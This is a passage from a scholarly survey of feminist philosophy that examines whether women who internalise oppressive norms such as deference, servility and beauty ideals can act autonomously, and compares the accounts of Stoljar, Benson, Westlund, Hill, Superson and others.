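Charles tests this on Diana Meyers's argument that ideals of feminine beauty damage women's autonomy, partly by making them permanently dissatisfied with themselves. She points out that men who tie their worth to their careers suffer in the same way. She cites Don Motta, who told the journalist Susan Faludi, after McDonnell Douglas laid him off, that he felt castrated because he could not support his family. Feminists do not usually think that the ideal of the male breadwinner oppresses men, yet by Meyers's standard it seems to damage Motta's autonomy as much as beauty ideals damage women's.

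Meyers could accept this and say that neither Motta nor the dissatisfied woman is fully autonomous. That reply would be consistent and might be true, but it would not explain the feminist intuition, which is specifically about oppressive norms.

### Being able to see that a norm is false

Stoljar's own explanation is that a woman who believes motherhood increases her worth believes something false. Because such women have internalised the norm, she writes, "they do not have the capacity to perceive it as false". The idea of normative competence she uses here has two earlier sources.

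One is Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant. JoJo grows up admiring his father, wholeheartedly adopts his values, and has the desires he wants to have. Procedural theories may therefore count him as autonomous. Wolf argues in a 1987 paper that he is neither free nor morally responsible, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. She holds that there are objective moral reasons and that a free person must be able to recognise them.

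The JoJo example may not give Stoljar's argument enough support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives points out, JoJo's upbringing may excuse him from full blame without showing that his acts are not his own. Luker's women had done nothing that needed excusing, and Stoljar asks only whether their preferences were their own. Our reluctance to blame JoJo does not obviously help answer that question.

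The other source is Paul Benson's early work, from 1987 to 1991. On his account, a free agent is aware of and appreciates the standards that apply in a particular area of life, and can use them in judging what to do. She does not have to recognise objective moral truths. The relevant standards come from the people and institutions she is connected to, such as her family, friends and workplace. Someone can therefore be competent in one area and not in another. The college student who feels bad about lacking "the right look" may choose her career freely while her pursuit of beauty is not free.

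Benson thought this helped him to recognise agency under oppression. Charles recounts an example Benson took from Angela Davis, of enslaved women who cared for their own families. Slave owners saw this care only as the work women were expected to do. By the standards of the enslaved community, the women were securing its survival, and their actions showed considerable power as free agents.

But Benson's version has trouble with the student, whose case he devised. She knows the fashion industry's standards thoroughly and applies them to herself with skill, so she is competent by the standards of those around her. To call her incompetent, Benson needs a better standard, and it is unclear where he can get one. He suggested that women could develop other norms together, for example through consciousness-raising, but this does not show that a woman who has never encountered those norms is incompetent.

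Stoljar avoids the problem by saying the norms are false, which brings her closer to Wolf. She then has to defend the view that there are truths about what makes a woman worthy. This seems easy in the case of Luker's women, since few people would argue that a childless woman is worth less than a mother. It is harder in the case of the Deferential Wife, who believes only that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. Many religious traditions teach something similar, and her belief is less plainly a mistake.

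Believing something false is also different from being unable to see that it is false. Benson emphasises that competent people can still choose badly, since competence requires much less than perfect judgement. So Stoljar needs evidence that the women *could not* have seen through the norms, not only that they did not. The wife has listened to the women's movement and kept her view. Hill's description leaves open whether she cannot grasp what is wrong with that view or understands the objections and disagrees.

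### Sperry's rereading of the interviews

Elizabeth Sperry doubts that Stoljar knows enough about Luker's women to judge them. In *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013), she distinguishes six ways a choice can be related to a deformed desire, and argues that the people making these choices are not all equally autonomous. She says that Stoljar and Anita Superson, who also holds that such desires are not a woman's own, rely on generalisations about women under oppression instead of looking at how particular women decided.

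Lee reports that Sperry reads the fertility norms differently. On Stoljar's interpretation, a woman risks pregnancy because she thinks that fertility will make her a real woman. On Sperry's, she may only know that the men she might marry think so. Marriage brought women great economic and social advantages in the 1960s, so a woman who wanted to marry had to deal with men's values whether or not she shared them. In that case, she has not internalised the norms but is responding sensibly to other people's prejudices.

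Other interviews contain no sign of the norms. Some women described themselves as people who take risks. One had stopped using contraception because having all the responsibility for it kept her from enjoying sex. Sperry sees her decision as a protest against oppressive expectations.

Sperry is surely right that Stoljar cannot infer from the norms of a woman's society what she has internalised. But this does not answer Stoljar's objection to the procedural theories. As Lee notes, Sperry still allows that a modest number of the women may have lacked autonomy for the reason Stoljar gives. If the intuition is correct, a single woman who has internalised the norm and still meets every procedural condition is enough to refute those theories.

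Sperry also concludes that attention to individual decisions favours a procedural or weakly substantive account of autonomy. This seems too quick, because normative competence is a fact about a person's psychology, and finding out whether a woman has it also requires looking closely at how she thinks.

### The oppressor who cannot see either

Lee accepts that internalised oppression can damage autonomy but thinks that Stoljar's explanation also applies to the wrong people. Lee's example is Meyers's "unregenerate macho male", who believes that a man should overpower his wife. He sometimes beats her to remind her of her place, and he respects himself for it. Sexist convention has blinded him to his own cruelty, and he cannot see that his norm is false, so he lacks normative competence. Stoljar must then say that he is no more autonomous than a woman who risked pregnancy to prove her worth.

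Lee finds this implausible because the two are in such different social positions. A woman who insists on contraception may get a reputation for sleeping around and damage her chances of marriage, whereas a man who stops beating his wife may at worst seem soft to his friends. Lee also cites Katharine Jenkins's point that where the law exempts husbands from rape charges, a woman lacks full control over sexual access to her own body simply by being married. Recognizing that gender norms are false would not give her that control. Lee concludes that the man is more autonomous, and that this makes it fairer to hold him liable for what he does.

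Stoljar could accept that the macho man lacks autonomy. Wolf accepts a similar result when she denies that JoJo, who shares his father's sadistic values, is free. Denying the macho man's autonomy need not mean excusing him, because many philosophers separate autonomy from responsibility. Lee considers holding him liable whether or not he is autonomous, but thinks this would neglect his social role.

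Lee's comparison is more convincing as evidence that autonomy depends on more than normative competence. The man and the woman may be equally unable to see through the norms they live by, but he has far more freedom to act differently, which normative competence does not measure. If autonomy also depends on a person's power and options, as Marina Oshana believes, then he is more autonomous overall. But his inability to recognise cruelty may still reduce his autonomy.

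### Do feminists share the intuition?

Benson once held a view much like Stoljar's, but by 2014 he doubted that feminists should accept her starting point. He argues that some women have strong reasons to live with mistaken norms of femininity and can still take real ownership of what they decide. He cites Marilyn Friedman, who says there is "another feminist intuition" to consider, that women in traditionally subordinate roles often express values worth caring about, and do so without being slavish.

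He also thinks that Stoljar's view doesn't adequately account for women who criticise a tradition from within. Many women have accepted restrictive norms in their youth and rejected them later. If internalising a norm had removed their capacity to see that it was false, it is hard to explain how they later saw it. Stoljar could say that they regained the capacity, perhaps by meeting women who thought differently. But then we should be slow to say that a woman who still accepts the norm lacks the capacity, since a single conversation may be enough to change her mind.

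Benson also objects that Stoljar's view conflicts with the feminist principle of taking women's experience seriously. Even if a woman regards herself as fully competent to answer for her choices, Stoljar would deny that those choices were autonomous if they rested on norms she could not see were false. Benson thinks it more natural to respect the woman's own sense of her authority, even if her upbringing has taught her to want things that harm her. This argument is weaker than the others, because taking someone's experience seriously does not require agreeing with her about everything. Benson's student would also presumably want to know if an industry had shaped her wishes for its own profit.

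Charles keeps the intuition but suspects that it does not depend on the belief's falsity. She argues that the belief that a woman's worth depends on her attractiveness to men is objectionable because it subordinates women to men. A woman who falsely believes she is worthless unless she learns Latin is not subordinated to anyone by that belief, and it would be odd to call it oppression. If Charles is right, the intuition may be a sound response to injustice, but we may learn little from it about self-government. She herself concludes that feminists should stop relying on the concept of autonomy to explain what is wrong with internalised oppression.

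### Stoljar's second attempt

Stoljar returned to the subject in a 2014 chapter on adaptive preferences, such as the fox's in the fable of the sour grapes. Serene Khader had denied that such preferences always show a lack of autonomy. Stoljar replied by distinguishing two models of adaptive preference, both of which she found in Jon Elster's work.

On the psychological processes model, a preference is adaptive because of the mechanism that produced it. Wanting what one cannot have is unpleasant, so the person unconsciously stops wanting it. A girl in a patriarchal household may come to prefer domestic chores in this way or through learning and experience, and her preference alone does not show which.

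However, a preference can be autonomous even if an unconscious process produced it. Donald Bruckner describes a woman whose husband dies. After mourning, she gradually stops wanting to share her life with him and begins to want a new partner. She does not choose or control this change, but it would be strange to say her new wish is not her own.

Christman's later test, based on alienation, does not separate the bad cases from the good ones either. Stoljar points out that it may even favour adaptation. The fox feels frustrated while he wants grapes he cannot reach, but once he stops wanting them, he has nothing left to feel alienated from. By this test, a girl who gives up the idea of a career to escape a similar frustration would become more autonomous.

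Stoljar thinks procedural theorists do better with procedural independence, Gerald Dworkin's safeguard against manipulation. Khader uses the example of an elderly Javanese woman to illustrate how women who go hungry to feed male relatives may be committed to their values and reflective about them. The woman had learned as a child that women must discipline themselves because they are superior to men, who cannot control themselves. For Stoljar, we also need to know how a woman like her acquired her values. If her elders coerced her into adopting them, or she never encountered an alternative, her present reflection is not independent.

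Stoljar says that this question can in principle be settled case by case, which partly answers Sperry's complaint. But she adds that if Ann Cudd and other theorists of oppression are right, indoctrination and manipulation commonly produce oppressed people's desires for their own oppression. If so, we can presume, until we learn otherwise, that such desires are not independent.

As Buss's objection to Dworkin suggested, procedural theorists have difficulty saying how coercion differs from an ordinary upbringing. Cudd argues that a purely factual description cannot distinguish a forced choice from one that is merely hard. We also need some standard for how much education is enough and which alternatives a girl ought to know about. Stoljar concludes that procedural theorists can explain why deformed desires are not autonomous only if they rely on a moral theory and so give up their moral neutrality.

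This is a real drawback, but perhaps smaller than Stoljar suggests. A theorist can hold moral views about how parents may treat their children and still place no limit on what the children may grow up to want. Meyers defends the values in her own theory in a similar way. Such a theory would rely on moral views but remain content-neutral, so a woman with a decent education and a free choice could still autonomously choose a life of service.

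On Stoljar's other model, the freedom to do otherwise model, the fault lies in a person's options. Elster suggested that necessity cannot have shaped a person's desire to do something if she is free both to do it and not to do it. But a short person who gives up hope of playing professional basketball is not free to do otherwise, and there is nothing wrong with adjusting to that. Martha Nussbaum therefore argues that we need a theory of justice to determine which options people have a right to. Vasanti, who put up with her husband's violence as part of a woman's lot, had adjusted to lacking something she was entitled to. Stoljar finds the same moral element in Joseph Raz, who holds that autonomy requires a choice among many morally acceptable options.

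The model can also apply to women in rich countries. Cudd describes couples in which the mother gives up paid work because the father earns more. Each couple decides rationally, but when many do the same, employers and others come to see women as unpaid carers, and women's prospects at work get worse. Stoljar does not call this adaptive preference formation, because the couples plan deliberately. But she argues that in both cases women have less freedom to do otherwise than comparable men.

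This gives Stoljar an answer to Luker's defence of rational bargaining. Harriet Baber argues that Vasanti may have weighed her options sensibly, since she would rather have a home and be beaten than be safe and homeless. Stoljar is willing to accept that, but weighing harms and benefits well is only one of the abilities that autonomy requires, and a woman can do it perfectly when all her options are bad.

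The Deferential Wife has a stronger claim to autonomy under the 2014 chapter than under the 2000 argument. If she would go on deferring even with good alternatives, as Garnett supposes, a lack of options did not shape her preference. If her parents also raised her without manipulation or coercion, she has procedural independence. Both models can then count her as autonomous, although she still lives by a norm that Stoljar thinks is false.

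In the same chapter Stoljar admits that her earlier paper merged two views, as Benson had pointed out in 2005. One is the strongly substantive view that some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. The other is that an autonomous person must have normative competence. The views give different results for a woman who sees what is wrong with a norm of female service and chooses to live by it anyway. Her preference is not autonomous on the first view, but it can be on the second, because she has the capacity that Luker's women supposedly lacked. Stoljar still believes that explaining the intuition requires some kind of substantive account, but no longer that the account must restrict what people can autonomously want. If she relies on normative competence alone, she has to give up the word "cannot" in her original statement of the intuition, because some women who live by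 oppressive norms may understand them very well.

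## Self-worth, self-trust and answering for oneself

Stoljar asks whether a woman can see that a norm is false, but other philosophers think how she regards herself matters more. A person may know which standards apply to her, reason well and endorse her own wishes, yet not think herself fit to act on them. Paul Benson, Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod all hold that she is then less autonomous, whatever she wants. Andrea Westlund's related test is whether a person holds herself answerable to those who question her commitments. None of these four accounts directly rules out any preference, so all of them allow that someone can serve others autonomously.

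### The physician's wife

The main case in Benson's 1994 article "Free Agency and Self-Worth" adapts the film *Gaslight* (1944). In the film, Gregory wants his wife Paula's jewels and tries to make her believe she is losing her mind. He takes a brooch out of her purse so that she will doubt her memory of putting it there. He also hides his watch in the purse and accuses her of stealing it. Robert Allen points out in "Free Agency and Self-Esteem" (2008) that Paula's case is no problem for a theory like Christman's, because she would reject her new opinion of herself if she knew how her husband had produced it.

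Benson therefore removes the deception. The woman in his version is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband is a respected physician, and she trusts him. He sincerely believes, as his profession does, that such behaviour shows a "hysterical" and unstable mind, and he treats her accordingly. She comes to believe it too. She feels helpless and disoriented, loses confidence in her decisions, and starts to avoid company because she feels unworthy to act in front of other people.

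There is nothing obviously wrong with the way she reached this belief. She does have the outbursts, and the explanation comes from an expert whose colleagues would agree with him. Most people form beliefs about their health in much the same way. If she looked back on the process, she would find no trick and nothing to resist, so she meets Christman's original condition. She might also endorse her wish to stay at home, since staying there seems sensible for someone in her state.

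Benson nevertheless thinks she has lost her free agency. She can still work out what to do, but she no longer trusts herself to do it competently. At a dinner party, for instance, she might think of a remark but keep quiet because she no longer thinks she can tell whether it is any good.

### Competence to answer

Benson says that she lacks a sense of her own worth. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, having this sense involves regarding oneself as "competent to answer for one's conduct" in light of the demands that, from one's own point of view, others might appropriately make.

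A person can have self-worth in Benson's sense without having high self-esteem. He may think himself a coward and still be ready to explain why he ran away. The demands he is ready to answer don't have to be good ones, because the definition lets him decide which apply. A gangster who would explain himself only to other gangsters could have self-worth in this sense. But the attitude always refers to what others might ask, so Benson's account is constitutively relational. Benson finds a similar loss of self-worth in severe shame, which can make a person want to disappear and can confuse his thinking.

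The 1994 article was about free agency, but by 2005 Benson was applying the idea to autonomy. Many theories hold that an action is my own if it is connected in the right way to my identity, for example to my deepest values. In "Taking Ownership", Benson instead argues that a person takes ownership of her actions by treating herself as answerable for them and claiming the authority to speak for them. His other chapter of that year, "Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy", starts from the thought that autonomous agents claim ownership of their reasons as well as their actions. One advantage of this view is that it does not require a unified self. A woman who is torn between her career and her family fails Frankfurt's test of wholeheartedness, but she can take ownership of whichever choice she makes.

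Benson calls his view weakly substantive because a person must regard herself as worthy of this authority. The encyclopedia suggests that the Deferential Wife may not, because oppression may have subtly lowered her sense of worth, so that she doesn't treat herself as the author of her own conduct. That is possible, but Hill's description does not show it. The physician's wife doubts her competence, but the Deferential Wife, judging by her reply to the women's movement, has no doubt that she can speak for herself, even if she gives little weight to her own interests.

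### Allen's content-neutral reply

Allen thinks that a content-neutral theory can explain what has happened to the physician's wife without Benson's extra condition. He first suggests that she would reject her own deliberations if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong. But the same would be true of someone who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken weather forecast, and relying on a falsehood does not make her less free. Allen therefore distinguishes between people who use their skills on bad information, like the person with the umbrella, and people who cannot use their skills properly, like the wife, whose skills the diagnosis has disabled.

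More exactly, it damages what Allen, following Robert Yanal, calls primary self-esteem, the ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct. The wife has become reluctant to look at herself, so she cannot regain the confidence she needs to deliberate. Allen's revised test is whether she would accept how she formed her motive if she knew all the facts about how her deliberative skills were working. She would not, because she would see that she "had given up on herself for no good reason". Benson replied in correspondence that the wife still has her deliberative skills. Allen grants this, but says the wife can no longer use them on anything important, such as deciding whom to see.

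Primary self-esteem is different from thinking well of oneself, and too much praise can damage it. Allen imagines a supervisor who gets a menial job done by regularly telling an insecure employee that nobody else in the department can do it right. The employee may come to depend on the praise until he can no longer examine himself critically. Allen also says that a person can freely choose a life of servitude if, on reflection, she would accept it as her calling. His example is Jesus and his followers.

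Allen rejects the social part of Benson's account altogether. He describes Friedrich, who believes he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich could never make anyone understand this decision. But he can still judge his conduct by his own ideals, and he had decided long before that he would withdraw if the people around him became intolerable. Allen concludes that Friedrich is free even though he can answer only to himself.

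Friedrich may not be a counterexample to Benson, whose definition covers only demands that the person himself thinks appropriate. If Friedrich thinks that his neighbours have no business questioning him, it doesn't matter that he could not satisfy them. He is a problem for Benson only if he thinks that they are entitled to an answer and that he cannot give one. In that case he is less obviously free.

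Allen deals better with the case of the physician's wife herself. His remedy works because telling her that her mind is sound would change how she sees her situation. There may be no such fact to tell the Deferential Wife. She holds a view about a woman's proper role, not a false belief about her own abilities, so she probably acts freely on Allen's test.

### Two kinds of self-trust

Allen thinks self-esteem matters because deliberation breaks down without it. Govier had made a similar argument about self-trust in 1993. She observed that women who had suffered rape or incest tended to blame and devalue themselves and to lose faith in their own judgement. A person's reflection on what she wants can guide her only if she relies on it. Govier thinks she can do this only if she has a sense of her basic competence and worth that survives other people's criticism. A procedural theorist can accept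 all of this, since Govier is describing what a person needs to carry out the procedure.

McLeod's 2002 account requires more. One of her examples is Anna, who miscarried at six weeks and felt considerable turmoil afterwards. People often tell women in Anna's position that the miscarriage was a blessing in disguise, or that it would have been worse to lose a baby. They do not think that such an early loss warrants grief. Without their sympathy, Anna comes to feel incompetent even to put her own emotions into words.

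McLeod defines self-trust as an "attitude of optimism about our own competence and moral integrity". She considers it a moral attitude because she thinks that when we act autonomously, we try to meet responsibilities to ourselves, and so to treat ourselves well. The self-trust that autonomy requires must also be justified, so someone who overestimates her competence does not have it.

McLeod's requirement that self-trust be justified has an awkward result. Suppose two women decide to manage their own savings and are equally confident, but only one knows anything about investment. McLeod would apparently have to say that the other woman is less autonomous in this matter. It seems more natural to say that she is governing herself, but doing it badly. Govier's account avoids this problem because it requires only that self-trust keep reflection going.

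The two accounts also seem to treat the Deferential Wife differently. She trusts her own judgement about marriage against criticism, as Govier requires, but she may trust it much less on matters where she defers to her husband's taste. McLeod can add that a woman who counts her interests as less important than her husband's is not treating herself well. McLeod does not forbid any specific preference, but a wife who wants to rank herself second would find it hard to meet the condition of treating herself well.

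### Answering to critics

Westlund starts from people whose lives have a stable direction that does not seem to come from them. She argues against Michael Bratman, who holds that a person's long-term policies speak for her because they hold her life together over time. Stoljar describes one of the cases in a symposium on Westlund's theory, which Benson (2011) opened with *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*. A woman who is depressed about her weight adopts a strict exercise policy, which comes to organise her life. Westlund thinks we would still want to tell her, "That's the depression speaking, not you!" If a woman's fixed policy is to defer to her husband, we might similarly say that the husband is speaking.

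Such women lack what Westlund calls responsibility for self. An autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to other critical perspectives on the commitments that guide her actions. She doesn't need to have examined these commitments already, be able to give reasons on demand, or win the argument, and her critics can be imaginary.

Only legitimate challenges count, and Herr explains in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* that a legitimate challenge must meet two conditions. The critic must have a relationship to the person that makes sense of the critic's concern, as a relative, neighbour or fellow citizen might. The challenge must also invite a kind of response that suits the context. So a woman does not fail the test if a rude stranger asks her to justify her marriage and she refuses.

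Westlund thinks the Deferential Wife does not answer for herself. If someone asks her why she is giving up her friends to move to another city, she explains what her husband wants. If they ask why his wishes should decide the matter, she refers them to his view again. She never offers a view of her own, however long the conversation lasts. Wieland makes the general point in *The Abnegated Self*: self-abnegating people can provide reasons and a narrative for what they do, but these are someone else's. Westlund's 2001 dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self*, adds that this kind of deference gets in the way of fully reciprocal relationships, since friends and lovers need to be able to deliberate together.

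But this may not describe the wife in Hill's text. She has an answer for her critics, and Hill does not say that she took it from her husband. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says that everything depends on how deep the deference goes. A deeply deferential woman hears every challenge "as addressed through her to someone else". Another woman may defer just as often but be willing to discuss whether she should. Hill's description could fit either woman.

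### Two fundamentalist women

Westlund makes the same distinction among religious women. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both sincerely accept a subordinate position in their homes and in society. One is prepared to take up and respond to other people's criticisms, even though they do not convince her. The other is not. Westlund holds that only the first woman governs herself. Both accept the same position, so the subordination itself cannot explain why the second woman lacks autonomy.

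Westlund developed the example in reply to Marina Oshana, who had argued that a woman who embraced subservience under the Taliban would not be autonomous. Herr doubts that there were many such women. She cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey's finding that the great majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban, openly or subtly, while the few who shared its ideology helped impose it on others. Philosophers can still use Westlund's pair to test a theory of autonomy, but the example is poor evidence of how women lived under that regime.

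In the symposium, Stoljar pointed out that both imagined women regard their faith as essential to who they are, so if only one of them is autonomous, the reason can't be that her values are more truly her own. Westlund agreed, and now accepts that a person can be authentic without being autonomous. A dogmatic person, for example, may act in character and still not govern herself.

Christman suggested that answerability must be a kind of competence, the ability to sift through one's reasons properly. If so, he argued, other people are not essential to it, because a machine programmed to ask the right questions would do just as well. Westlund replied that a deeply deferential woman may be perfectly capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, but she doesn't expect this of herself. An answerable person feels that she owes an answer to those who can legitimately ask for one, and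 practice at arguing with a machine would not necessarily give her that feeling.

Westlund's chapter *Autonomy and Self-Care* (2014) tries to explain why governing oneself should involve answering to others. A person who cares about something normally also cares whether she is right to care about it. Only someone who did not take her own concerns seriously could be untroubled by the charge that one of them was misplaced. Westlund calls this concern for one's own reasons a form of self-care, and says that it does not involve judging oneself positively. She finds it missing in some of the women Carol Gilligan interviewed about abortion decisions, who did not see themselves as making the decision they faced and said that they had "no choice" because of what other people wanted from them.

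A "social chameleon" who changes her concerns whenever someone objects to them is not governing herself. Westlund expects an autonomous person to defend her concerns at first, and to reconsider them when the criticism warrants it. But an autonomous person need not take every criticism seriously. Westlund thinks a devoted father can refuse to entertain doubts about whether to care for his child without losing any autonomy.

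But the unresponsive fundamentalist woman could say the same about her faith. She may find it as obtuse to ask whether God wants her to obey her husband as the father finds it to ask whether to love his child. Westlund admits that people can be wrong about which challenges are serious, but to tell these two cases apart, she needs a standard for when a challenge deserves consideration.

### Whether answerability is free of values

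Westlund originally called her condition formal, meaning content-neutral. Benson argues in the symposium that it cannot be entirely formal. Holding oneself answerable means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about when anyone owes an explanation. Westlund also counts only legitimate challenges, so she relies on norms of legitimacy. Benson adds that before a person can hold herself answerable, she must think herself competent and worthy to answer. He does not see this as a problem, because he thinks a theory can include such values and still allow for people who reject liberal ideas of self-worth or live in unequal relationships.

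Westlund replies that a person has to be answerable but does not have to believe in answerability. Similarly, theorists of reflective endorsement do not require anyone to endorse the endorsement test. People can also argue about which challenges are legitimate. Westlund concedes that severe self-doubt could destroy autonomy, but it would do so on almost any formal theory, because it would disable the abilities these theories rely on. She therefore doubts that formal and weakly substantive views differ sharply, and thinks the important distinction is between both of these and strongly substantive views.

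Benson seems right that answerability involves values. But like the values in Meyers's theory, they concern how a person holds her commitments and not what she may be committed to.

Benson and Westlund still disagree about self-worth. A woman might believe she is unworthy to speak about religion, yet when her sister questions her obedience to her husband, she explains it, listens to the objection and worries about it for days. Benson thinks her low view of her own standing diminishes her autonomy. Westlund thinks people can function as answerable even while they are confused about whether they are. In her view, holding oneself answerable is already a kind of self-respect and needs no separate belief in one's worth. Westlund's verdict seems better in this case, because the woman is doing everything that her supposed unworthiness would prevent. In practice, however, many women who felt so unworthy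 would say nothing.

### Confident defenders of oppressive norms

Stoljar objects that these accounts classify the people most affected by oppression as autonomous. Benson's student, for example, may consider herself competent to answer for her beauty treatments because she could justify them by the fashion industry's norms. According to the encyclopedia, people who fully embrace an oppressive norm often have the confidence they need to defend it. A woman who has begun to doubt the norm may well find it harder to speak for herself.

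Westlund can exclude some of these people, because she thinks that too much confidence also destroys answerability. In the symposium, James Rocha raised the case of Clayton Bigsby, a character in a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who does not know that he is black. He has written scores of books defending his views, and Rocha thinks Westlund must call him autonomous even after he learns the truth. She disagrees, because Bigsby cannot entertain the possibility that he is wrong and so is in the grip of his values.

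This does not help with a woman who defends an oppressive norm and really does consider the objections. Westlund accepts that such a woman is autonomous because, whatever shaped her values, she now holds them open to her own review. Stoljar argues in her chapter *Answerability* (2018) that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. Anyone who shares Stoljar's feminist intuition will probably agree, since the woman's preference still rests on the norm. But without that intuition, it is hard to say what more the woman would have to do to govern herself.

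The test is also difficult to apply. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, recommends it as a guide to deciding whom to call autonomous. Lee's example is Jane, a contented housewife who would count as non-autonomous on Stoljar's theory and would strongly object to being told so. Telling her this without asking for her reasons would be disrespectful and might misjudge those reasons. But Lee warns that listening to people's answers can give articulate people too much credit and obscure oppressive influences. Westlund does not require anyone to be articulate, but an observer may have little else to judge by.

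Stoljar raises a related problem about women who never get the chance to answer criticism. People learn to respond to criticism through education and open debate, so in a society that denies girls schooling, many may never develop the disposition. Others may have it but never meet anyone who questions their way of life. Westlund thinks most cultures are complex enough to offer some starting point for criticism. Even where there is none, she sees an important difference between a woman who would be open to a challenge and one who would not. She points out that most of us have values that nobody has ever challenged, and we do not usually conclude that we lack autonomy in holding them. That is a fair reply about what autonomy is, but in the most closed societies nobody may be able to tell the two women apart.

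### Gaslighting and one's own reasons

Recent work on gaslighting discusses the kind of case Benson began with. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, argues that gaslighting aims at domination and succeeds when the victim acquiesces because she has lost her self-respect. Benson's physician honestly believes his diagnosis and does not obviously aim to dominate. Daventry's account, in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons*, does not require that aim. It holds that a victim of gaslighting comes to believe falsely that she is not a source of reasons in some domain, which may be epistemic, moral or both.

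Paula's case is epistemic, because she stops treating her own memory as a reason to believe anything. Daventry takes a moral case from Kate Abramson. A senior male academic slaps a junior colleague on the behind. When she reports it, another colleague asks her to have some sympathy for an old man, and a third tells her not to be so sensitive. Nobody denies that it happened, but she comes to think that her objection gives no one, including herself, a reason to act.

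Daventry argues that Benson has overlooked how answerable many of these victims feel. Paula accepts the blame for stealing the watch, and the junior academic thinks she would be wrong to complain. But a person can accept blame without thinking herself competent to answer for what she did, and Paula cannot begin to explain why she would have taken the watch. The academic is a better counterexample because she could explain why she did not pursue the complaint, and she would be appealing to standards she accepts.

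Daventry's own explanation is that a person who does not see herself as a source of reasons can be moved only by reasons from outside, and so is not guiding herself. An oppressive upbringing can have the same effect without gaslighting. If the academic had learned as a girl that other people's comfort comes first, she might never have reported the slap.

Daventry also tells the true story of Jane Mickelson, from the podcast *Hidden Brain*. As a child, Mickelson learned to keep the peace with a volatile father and stepmother. In college she visited Philip, a man she hardly knew, who drove her to what he said was a fraternity party. It turned out to be a wedding reception, and Philip had told his family and friends that she was the bride. She was deeply uncomfortable, but she played along for most of the weekend and attended his graduation as his wife. Philip had not threatened her. She later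 said she had been "like a hypnotized person". In Daventry's view, Mickelson was not acting autonomously, because she did not treat her own discomfort as a reason to stop. Daventry sees the same failing in some wives who defer to their husbands, and concludes that autonomy requires a certain kind of self-respect.

This argument depends on what it means to be a source of reasons. It could mean that a person's own judgement settles what she has reason to do. Someone who lacked that would be taking her direction from others, so she would not be governing herself. But it could also mean that her own comfort, wishes and interests count among the reasons. A woman who gives most of her income to strangers because their needs are greater sets many of her own interests aside, yet we would not conclude that someone else is running her life. Mickelson seems to have lost both kinds of self-respect that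 weekend. The Deferential Wife gives her own interests little weight, but she may have judged for herself that they deserve no more. To show that she is not autonomous, Daventry would need a further argument that a person cannot govern herself while she believes that she matters less than someone else.

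## Ruling out servile desires by their content

Daventry lacked an argument that a person cannot govern herself while she believes that she matters less than someone else. Some philosophers look for one in the content of servile desires. If the content of a desire to be subordinate makes it defective, then reflection, confidence and willingness to answer critics will not repair it. Thomas Hill's work on servility is the usual starting point, and Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, lists him among the strongly substantive theorists, although Hill was describing a vice. Susan Babbitt and Sonya Charles write about autonomy directly, while Anita Superson writes mainly about rational choice.

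### Hill's diagnosis

Hill wanted to explain how servility can be a vice when the servile person gives up only what is hers. Besides the Deferential Wife, he discussed an "Uncle Tom" who gives way to white people, and a self-deprecating man who thinks his failures have left him with no claim on others. As Hill later summarised his view, people have equal basic rights as human beings, whatever their talent, social position or accomplishments. They do not have to earn these rights, so the self-deprecating man cannot have lost them by failing. A servile person may be unaware of her equal status, or may know about it but value it less than she should. She then lets others violate her rights at will, or too readily declines to exercise them.

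Hill gave two answers to the objection that a wife who always gives way consents to it, and so may be waiving her rights as a lender does when forgiving a debt. First, someone who doesn't know about a right, or doesn't grasp its importance, has not really waived it. A woman who has never heard that she owns half a house does not give her share away by failing to claim it. Second, he thought there are some rights that nobody can waive. However willing someone is to let others humiliate her, they still owe her a minimum of respect. Hill added that anyone who respects morality must respect the rights it gives people, including her own, so a servile person can do wrong even if she harms nobody else.

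None of this means that deference itself is wrong. A man who bows to a bigoted employer because his children would otherwise go hungry may fully understand his rights. The Deferential Wife's case is less certain. She accepts that women are men's equals in mind and body, but she could accept this without believing that they have equal rights. If she thinks her husband is entitled to her service, she has misunderstood her rights. But she may understand them perfectly well and only think that serving is a good way for her to live, in which case Hill would have to show that she undervalues her rights.

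In "Self-respect reconsidered", Hill still thought this account might explain his original cases, but not every failure of self-respect. People also respect themselves for exceptional qualities, and someone with no special merits may lack that sort of self-respect without misunderstanding or undervaluing her rights. This helps to explain the wife's pride. She respects herself for looking after her family well, but she may still think that her husband's wishes have a stronger claim than her own. A violinist who knows she is mediocre can still run her own life, so if autonomy requires either sort of self-respect, it must be the sort that concerns rights.

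### Superson's extra condition

On a common theory of rational choice, people choose rationally when they do what best satisfies their desires. The theory gives no grounds for criticising a desire to be somebody's slave, as long as the person pursues it efficiently. Philosophers who find this too permissive often test the desires themselves. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want.

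Such tests deal well with factual mistakes. Someone who wants more mushrooms would stop wanting them if he knew they were poisonous. But Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that conditions such as full information and the absence of psychosis do not exclude women's slavish desires. Suppose the Deferential Wife has no psychosis and learns how divorced women fare financially, how marriage laws developed, and what other lives would feel like. She may still want to put her husband first, because ranking his interests above hers is not a prediction that the facts could disprove.

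Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant, under which we ask what it would be rational for the agent to desire if she appreciated her equal worth. Superson holds that the features that make a desire deformed would also make it irrational for such an agent to adopt it.

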